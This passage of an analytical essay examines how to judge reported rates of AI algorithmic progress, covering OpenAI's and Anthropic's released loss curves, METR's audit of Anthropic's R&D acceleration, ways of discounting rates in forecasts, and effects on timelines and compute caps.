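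HRM's score was real, but the original claim lacked the baseline that would have shown its cause. Later work supports this interpretation. The Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters that refines its own answers, solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1, and the paper describing it won first place among papers in ARC Prize's 2025 awards.

What outsiders can check depends on what the developer releases:

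| Released | Outsiders can check | Outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Model size, compute per token, scores on any new test | Number of training tokens, failed experiments, use of a teacher |
| Training code and data | Effect of each component, a better-tuned baseline, results at small scale | The full-sized run, unless someone pays to repeat it |
| Neither | Scores, through the developer's product | Compute used and the cause of the gain |

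Anyone can confirm from DeepSeek-V3's weights that it has 37 billion active parameters, but they have to take DeepSeek's word that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Moonshot released the code for its version of the Muon optimizer, along with checkpoints from Moonlight's training, so other groups can test the optimizer on models they can afford to train. Open code is usually more useful than open weights for judging an efficiency gain, because a critic can rerun the comparison with a carefully tuned baseline, which the developer may not have used.

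Muse Spark belongs in the last row. The Decoder reports that Meta released it without open weights, and *Life After Llama* lists its parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can't calculate 6ND for the new model, so they can't check even the simplest part of the claim. They can measure the finished model's performance, but that also reflects reinforcement learning and the time the model spends reasoning, neither of which is part of Meta's pretraining comparison.

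Disclosure laws do little to help outsiders check such a claim, because neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a developer that announces a tenfold gain to show how it trained the baseline. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and training time and give this information to regulators on request, but not to publish it. Developers of openly released models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's falls below that threshold. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish reports about them, and the largest of these developers must also publish safety frameworks.

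## Reading the progress data that developers release

Some developers have begun to release measurements covering several years of their own models. The baseline in such a trend is the developer's earlier rate of improvement, so a slow early period makes later progress look larger, just as a badly tuned baseline does in a single comparison. If a failed project holds a company back for two years, the company's recovery will look like an acceleration.

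### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss (or log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI base models, starting with GPT-3.5. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining and had no further training. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki conceded that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but considered the industry's need for shared safety measures more urgent.

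Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

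On these lines, the loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, and then by about 0.12 in nine months, which is about seven times as fast. Over a short stretch of a scaling curve, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, so a loss that falls seven times as fast requires the yearly growth factor in effective compute to be raised to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute had tripled every year before the break, it would have to grow by 3 to the power 7.1, or about 2,400x, every year after it. The faster fall in loss therefore doesn't mean that algorithmic progress is seven times as fast.

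Even a tripling of effective compute each year would have been slow, because the historical trend is about 12x. Training compute at the frontier has grown 4.2x a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by a further 2.83x. If OpenAI had kept up that 12x pace before the break, the steeper line after it would imply nearly 50-million-fold growth a year, which is not credible. Either OpenAI's base models improved unusually slowly before 2026, or the loss on this particular code doesn't follow effective compute in the usual way.

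### Five explanations for the break

The possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Researchers found better methods faster | New methods beat old ones by a wide margin at equal compute, and most of them date from late 2025 or 2026 |
| OpenAI used more training compute | The break disappears when loss is plotted against compute |
| Pretraining stalled, and OpenAI then used the accumulated research at once | The early line is unusually flat, the steep stretch is short, and developers that did not stall show a smaller break |
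| The tokenizer changed | The loss shifts at the model that introduced the new tokenizer, and the shift disappears when loss is measured per byte |
| The test set is too small or too narrow | Other texts show no break |

The stall is the best supported of these. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then OpenAI also had much more compute than it had used for earlier models. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. gw doesn't claim to be certain that this happened, but considers it the hypothesis that other explanations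 have to beat.

The individual models fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5 because it was a larger model. Comparing these two models shows an efficiency gain only if GPT-5.5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5.

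OpenAI's plot has dates on its horizontal axis, so it can't separate the growth of compute from everything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but asks for the same plot with training FLOP on that axis, which would be the most useful addition.

Research that a company holds back and then uses all at once is still algorithmic progress, but it appears in the trend later than it happened. Suppose OpenAI's researchers found improvements totaling 8x over two years and put them all into one model. The true rate is 2.83x a year, but a line fitted to the months around the release would show the whole 8x. Averaging over the full record avoids this problem. From 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted lines give an average fall of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before the break and less than a third of the rate after it.

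A change of tokenizer could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the steep one. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new one produced 3% fewer tokens, a model with a loss of 1.0 per token would see its loss rise by 0.03 even if it predicted the text equally well. That would hide more than a year of progress at the earlier rate. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this change alone can't have made the loss fall faster in 2026. Measuring loss per byte, as Magic did for its efficiency claim, would remove the doubt about the tokenizer's effect.

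The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Because every model is tested on the same code, an unusually hard file affects all the scores, so chance is unlikely to produce a steady fall across several models. A narrow test set is a greater risk than a small one because, as with Magic's tests, part of the gain could come from training on more text that resembles the test.

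### What loss leaves out

Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, nor METR's index changed trend in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat. The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports.

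According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could therefore keep improving its products while pretraining stalled. A forecaster who applied the sevenfold acceleration to capabilities would predict a jump that appears in neither index.

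Kaplan released Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different texts, so readers can compare only the shapes of the curves, not the levels. The shapes support the view that OpenAI's flat period exaggerated its later acceleration, but not that it explains all of it, because Anthropic's curve bends too.

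Kaplan finds loss useful for research, for instance for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit development. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's capability scores but barely changed the loss. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as Larsen and colleagues warned. Because companies can shift effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the share of progress that doesn't appear in a loss curve can change from year to year.

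### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had far more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR studied the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

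Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

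These figures measure capability growth, which comes from both compute and algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if compute grows no faster than before, faster algorithmic progress must account for all of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that in that case algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of capability growth.

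The effect on an annual rate is large. Suppose that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, that training compute keeps growing 4.2x a year, and that algorithms had been improving 3x a year:

| Acceleration of the index | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| none | 3x |
| 1.1x | 3.9x |
| 1.4x | 8x |
| 1.9x | 29x |
| 2.9x | 370x |

METR's range of 1.1x to 2.9x is compatible both with almost no change in algorithmic progress and with a rate that would have seemed implausibly high a year earlier. The index also includes gains made after pretraining, so none of these figures is comparable to a rate estimated from loss.

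### The starting stretch in Anthropic's index

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the first case, Anthropic's own earlier figures would be a weak baseline.

Scoring a model too low can make acceleration look larger or smaller, depending on which model it is. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 a year before that. Suppose the true index rose from 100 to 125 over 20 months and then to 154 in the following year, an acceleration of 1.9x. The acceleration would appear to be 2.4x if testers had scored the middle model 3 points too low, but 1.7x if they had instead scored the first model 3 points too low. Anthropic could check for such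 errors by running its old models again with its current testing software. METR's fitted lines use more than three models, so a single bad score would affect them less than it does in this example.

Brinsa also reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The choice of baseline matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which, by Cotra's account, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capabilities progress from before AI contributed much to research. METR instead compared recent progress with an average over 19 months. If the fastest sustained rate was 1.2 times that average, an acceleration of 1.9x over the average is only 1.6x over the fastest rate, which is below the threshold. Cotra nevertheless reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

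Anthropic's models may instead have made one large jump and then continued to improve at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the Mythos series. Including the unreleased models makes this much less likely and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

Progress could have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Starting the new trend ten weeks later raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay picked the models and dates by eye, so these lines don't replace METR's estimate, but they show that a moderate acceleration can look like a doubling if a jump has to be fitted as part of the slope.

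### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

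Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, a company has good reason to double its research compute too, because it has twice as many ideas to test. Progress then becomes twice as fast (2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2). On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from labour and 45% from compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained.

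Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what would have been profitable for Anthropic, rather than from a measurement. If additional compute becomes more expensive as a company uses more, the company will buy less, and AI's share rises. That share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5x with every doubling of compute use. Anthropic could probably pay for a large increase, since Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that its revenue is growing about 10x a year. Some researchers METR interviewed also said that AI let them try many more experiments at once, which fits Tadepalli's account.

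METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic had not had AI, it would have had less reason to buy the extra research compute, so it would have lost both contributions, and 80% could be right. If it had had AI but not the extra research compute, it would have kept only the 44%. The 44% figure matters more to a forecaster who expects compute to become scarce and to a government considering limits on compute.

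nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, doubts that AI assistance caused the break at all. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. Looked at company by company, that acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore accelerated once, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later.

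Epoch AI found a change around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. This pattern makes it plausible that a new kind of training can make an index rise faster for years without any help from AI systems that do research.

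Anthropic's loss curve is evidence that reasoning training isn't the whole explanation. According to Kaplan, reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, yet Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, something else about pretraining must have improved. Reasoning training could still have started the break in late 2025, with better pretraining sustaining it afterwards, which would agree with METR's view that the causes changed over time. If late reasoning training is the explanation, the future trend should be a steeper but straight line, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development. One year of data is too short to tell which is happening.

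### What an audit can establish

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most direct evidence of its rate. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration mostly to AI are also missing.

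Outside readers can still learn something from such an audit. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and could disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence. It also found things that Anthropic's public statements did not convey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative answer, and that the survey was weak evidence in any case.

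An audit of this kind is good for catching errors and misleading summaries. It can also make the claim of some acceleration more credible, because people without a stake in the company have seen the internal data. But it can't give outsiders a rate they can use with confidence, because the published evidence is consistent with anything from 1.1x to 2.9x and the evidence that might narrow the range is secret. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and the METR team was not unanimous. METR also admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

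Developers could make their progress data easier to interpret without revealing how any method works. They could publish the training compute behind each point on their loss curves and report the loss per byte on several kinds of text, including some that an outsider chose. They could also publish how fast their research compute has grown, which Tadepalli's central argument currently has to assume. An approximate date for each major improvement would show whether a burst of progress came from recent discoveries or from a backlog of earlier ones.

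The most informative single test, proposed by Davidson, is for a developer to train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute. A larger training budget can't explain any improvement in the result. Last year's flagship is also a fairly strong baseline, since the company had strong reasons to train it well. The test costs less than a new flagship, and the developer needs to publish only the two losses and an estimate of how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new loss. The test can't distinguish new discoveries from a backlog of older ones, because methods that a company discovered in 2024 and first used in 2026 would count as this year's. OpenAI has already released GPT-4.5's loss, so it could run the test by training a model with its 2026 methods and GPT-4.5's compute, then comparing the two losses.

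## Discounting a reported rate of progress in a forecast

Until developers publish such tests, forecasters have to use the rates already in print and may reasonably want to lower them. They should first decide which quantity the forecast needs. They can then choose an estimate of that quantity, correct it for known faults in its construction, and widen the uncertainty interval for faults of unknown size. They should correct each fault only once.

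### Choosing the quantity

To forecast when a small group could reproduce today's best model, a government needs the rate of catch-up progress, because the group can train on the output of models that others paid to develop. Scher expects catch-up progress of about 20x a year. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considered 16x to 26x a year reasonable, or slightly high, for the fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score.

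Someone predicting the best model of 2029 needs the rate of progress at the frontier, where training runs keep growing. If a treaty or a chip shortage holds training runs at their present size, the forecaster needs the rate of progress at constant compute instead.

A three-year forecast shows how much the choice matters. None of these rates measures catch-up progress:

| Rate per year | Saving after three years | What the rate measures |
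|---|---|---|
| 2.83x | 23x | Fall in the compute needed for a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023, including better data, while training runs grew (Ho and colleagues, 2024) |
| 2.1x | 9x | Gain over an LSTM at frontier compute, 2012–2023, without better data (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| 1.6x | 4x | Gain from better recipes and data in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 (Patel and Han) |

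The three rates in the table measure different things, so the lower ones are not simply more careful versions of the highest, and their average would not be meaningful. The 2.1x leaves out data and tokenizers, and adding the published estimates for both raises it to about 2.4x. The 1.6x leaves out gains that appear only in large training runs. A forecaster who replaces 2.83x with 1.6x switches from growing compute to constant compute, from loss to benchmark scores, and from a record that begins with LSTMs to one that begins with GPT-2, and may not have removed any false gains.

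Converting one quantity into another adds error. In their study of a capability index, Ho and colleagues also estimated how much capability rose each year for a fixed amount of compute, and their estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units. At the index's average relation between compute and capability, those figures correspond to efficiency gains of 1.8x and about 14,000x a year. Starting from an estimate measured in the quantity the forecast needs is safer, even if it rests on fewer models.

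### The rule for one-off errors

Suppose an estimate covers T years and overstates the total saving by a factor of k, perhaps because the developers of the oldest model trained it badly. If R is the reported annual rate, the true total is Rᵀ/k and the true annual rate is

R / k^(1/T)

A tenfold overstatement over 11 years lowers 2.83x a year only to about 2.3x, while a twofold overstatement in a one-year claim halves it. The table gives the corrected rate when the reported one is 2.83x:

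| Overstatement of the total | One-year record | Three-year record | Eleven-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| 3x | 0.9x | 2.0x | 2.6x |
| 10x | 0.3x | 1.3x | 2.3x |

A result below 1x means the error is larger than the reported gain. A badly trained old model therefore has little effect on a rate estimated over many years, but it can account for all the progress a developer claims for a single year.

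The rule does not apply to errors that recur every year. If a share s of each year's logarithmic gain is false, a reported rate R corresponds to a true rate of R^(1−s), however long the record is. If s is one half, a reported 2.83x becomes about 1.7x. Multiplying together the gains claimed in papers with weak baselines produces this kind of error, and so does training that targets benchmarks more closely every year.

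The same arithmetic shows how much of a rate comes from one invention. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of about 340 to the 3,360x gain behind the 2.1x rate. Without it, the rate would be about 1.2x. The Transformer's gain is real, so removing it does not correct an error, but extrapolating 2.1x assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements of similar value.

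### Correcting once, then widening

A forecaster should discount for weak baselines in papers only when the estimate is built from the gains those papers claim. The 2.83x rate comes from a regression that did not use the papers' baseline comparisons, so the discount does not apply to it. A forecaster who chooses 1.6x because frontier progress depends on growing compute has already accounted for scale-dependent gains and should not lower the rate for them again.

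Suppose the forecast concerns pretraining at the frontier over the next three years, starting from a reported rate of 2.83x a year. The earliest models in the record probably wasted more compute than the latest. If they wasted three times as much (an assumption, since nobody has measured it), the rule with T = 11 lowers the rate to 2.56x a year. The forecast compute saving after three years then falls from 23x to 17x.

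Selection bias needs different treatment because its direction is unknown. In Whitfill's simulation, the true growth rate was about half the estimate under moderate selection in one direction and 2.7 times the estimate under moderate selection in the other. Applying those factors to the logarithm of 2.56x gives annual rates of 1.6x and 13x, or savings of 4x and 2,200x after three years. The simulation covered only data efficiency, so these figures are a rough guide to the width of the interval, but the adjustments are much larger than the correction for waste. A forecaster who doesn't know the direction of the bias should keep the central estimate but put a much wider range around it.

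### Corrections that raise the rate

Leading developers keep many of their methods and compute figures secret, so the datasets leave out some of the best models. Shah would usually expect this to make estimates of progress too low. But leaving out a particular model can make an estimate too high, as the omission of OpenAI's o1 might have done in Scher's data. Nobody has measured the overall effect.

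Gains made after pretraining are a stronger reason to raise a rate that comes from pretraining loss. The Epoch AI essay lists a post-training gain of 3x a year from Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic calls this an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Multiplying it by 2.83x gives 8.5x a year. The essay also lists a one-off gain of roughly 10x from early reasoning models on mathematics and science benchmarks. The same rule applies to this gain, except that it raises the rate instead of lowering it. Spread over three years, it raises 2.83x to 6.1x, and spread over 11 years, only to 3.5x. A forecaster should use only one of these adjustments, because the 3x may already include the arrival of reasoning models.

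Rates fitted to older models may also be out of date. On the three capability measures where Epoch AI found a change when reasoning models arrived, those models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. A forecast about other kinds of work should include only part of that acceleration.

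### Ho's guess of 10x a year

Ho combines these considerations in the Epoch AI essay and guesses that progress is 10x a year for all training compute, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Over three years, that compounds to a 1,000x reduction in the compute needed, with a range of 8x to 125,000x. Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next.

Ho's reasons are that several methods find rapid progress, that figures from AI companies agree with that finding, and that pretraining studies miss most of post-training. Better data could account for much of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

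Ho also gives a good argument against the guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year implies a nearly millionfold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. At 2.83x a year the difference would be about 500x, and at 1.6x about 17x. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain part of the millionfold difference but is not convinced that they explain all of it. The argument is weaker if progress has sped up since post-training became important, which Ho considers possible, because 10x a year would then apply only to the last part of the six years.

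Lower estimates mostly cover fewer sources of progress. The reconstruction from the LSTM gives about 2.2x a year at the frontier, excluding post-training and data experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gets 1.3x from a list that also leaves out data. Neither figure refutes a guess of 10x for all sources combined. For pretraining alone, though, the evidence favours 2x or 3x over 10x, and the rest of Ho's figure depends on post-training gains that nobody has measured well.

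### Discounts in existing forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, based on a comparison with the brain, and when developers would have that much effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the section on algorithmic progress, in which Cotra admits to having done "very little research". She started from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months and an older survey of six fields, which suggested 13 to 36 months. She then assumed slower progress than either source implied, because researchers had been able to optimise directly for those narrow benchmarks, which nobody could do for human-level AI, and because human-level AI might need progress on several separate problems at once.

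These were sensible reasons, but the rate she started from was already low. As Epoch AI points out, choosing an easier target makes algorithmic progress look smaller, and AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. A halving every 16 months is 1.7x a year, and Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's final rate at about 1.3x, so her discount halved the rate on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, the starting rate was only about half of the 3x a year that Epoch AI later estimated. The low starting rate therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 1.3x and 3x, and the discount accounts for the rest. Over ten years, 1.3x a year compounds to 14x and 3x a year to 59,000x.

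Astral Codex Ten treats 3x as the actual rate and attributes most of the error in Cotra's timeline to her lower rate. But that figure comes from the same 2024 regression whose faults a forecaster is trying to correct. If it is too high, Cotra's discount was less excessive than it appears. Her use of a fixed rate is harder to defend. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data than Cotra had, objected that using single values for such inputs made the model overconfident. The model gave a chance of less than 10% to timelines as short as today's median.

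Epoch AI avoided that fault in a 2023 forecasting model by making the discount a probability distribution. The model takes the rate of progress in computer vision and multiplies its logarithm by a "domain transfer multiplier", which allows for faster or slower progress in the systems relevant to the forecast. The multiplier has a median of 0.66 and an 80% interval of about 0.36 to 1.24. If vision improves 2.5x a year, the median gives 1.8x and the interval gives 1.4x to 3.1x. The model also slows progress as the total gain approaches a limit, whose median is about five orders of magnitude beyond 2023. This kind of discount is better because it allows for the possibility that the starting rate is too low. But the numbers are opinions from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, not measurements of error.

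Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put software progress at roughly one doubling a year. According to Ho, Davidson also allowed for researchers' focus on benchmarks. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework. Davidson attributes the difference to higher spending, help from AI in research, and using large amounts of compute to run the systems. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that newer data on compute and algorithms moves the median in Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Algorithms alone don't explain that change, since compute and algorithms both grew faster than Davidson had expected.

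The AI Futures Project's forecasters discount the date their model produces more than the rate of progress they put into it. They predict when AI will be able to do all of a leading company's coding. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved a median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then used newer evidence to move Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

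In its next update, the AI Futures Project corrected a known fault by adding the time a company needs to retrain its models before new algorithms can help. Lifland again lengthened the resulting timeline to allow for unknown errors, but by less than before, because the team had tested the model more thoroughly. A colleague instead widened the distribution, which lowered the probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Adjusting the date allows for errors that nobody has identified, but a reader can't tell how much of the adjustment concerns algorithmic progress, and may count the same doubt twice by also lowering the rate of progress.

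No single percentage discount would have suited all these forecasts. Halving the logarithmic rate would reduce 2.83x to 1.7x, but Cotra halved a rate that was already low. Halving would also leave too much of the speedup claimed for the optimizer Sophia, which had no significant advantage in a fair test. A standard discount would lower rates from one-year and eleven-year records by the same percentage, although the same one-off error distorts the one-year rate far more. It could also only lower a rate, while missing post-training gains and some kinds of selection bias are reasons to raise it.

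### What a lower rate does to timelines and compute caps

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run. The table gives the number of years until developers reach it:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Training compute grows 4.2x a year | Training compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2.83x | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 2.1x | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| 1.6x | 3.6 | 14.7 |

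If compute keeps growing, even a large cut in the rate of algorithmic progress delays the capability by less than a year. With constant compute, the same cut more than doubles the wait. But the 2.83x rate comes from a period of growing compute and the 1.6x rate from runs of fixed size, so the best-matched entries are 2.8 years for growing compute and 14.7 years for constant compute. A forecaster who expects compute to stop growing should lower the rate of algorithmic progress as well as the rate of compute growth.

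A slowdown in experiments could lower the rate further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a formula of the same form as Charles Jones's but, partly for simplicity, counts only compute as research input. By this formula, halving the growth rate of research compute would eventually slow algorithmic progress from 3.5x a year to about 1.9x. The formula exaggerates the slowdown if more or better researchers can make up for missing compute.

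The rate of algorithmic progress determines how long a treaty that caps training runs would work. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. Better algorithms would bring the capability under the cap after 4.4 years at 2.83x a year, or 9.8 years at 1.6x. If somebody already has a model with that capability, and others can train on its output, the catch-up rate applies, and at 20x a year the cap would last about 18 months.

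The rate of algorithmic progress also affects how soon inspectors verifying an international AI agreement would have to monitor small data centres, which are easier to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate that at 3x a year, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. At 1.6x a year, the same tenfold fall would take almost five years, which would give inspectors more time. Cheaper hardware would still shorten that time for developers limited by money, since Scher and Thiergart estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3x a year.

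Past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to progress under a cap on compute, and Forethought argues that they could be too high or too low. Without growing compute, researchers would lose the gains that come from scaling up existing methods. But researchers only recently became able to test methods that need large training runs, so many such methods may remain to be found at today's scale. Forethought is more doubtful about *AI 2040*, a plan that would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Scale-dependent methods would be harder to hold back because larger runs would make them more valuable and easier to notice.

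A forecaster who wants the most likely date can use the interval's central rate, but treaty drafters should set the cap and its review dates using a rate near the upper end. If they use the central rate and progress turns out faster, the cap may fail before anyone revises it.
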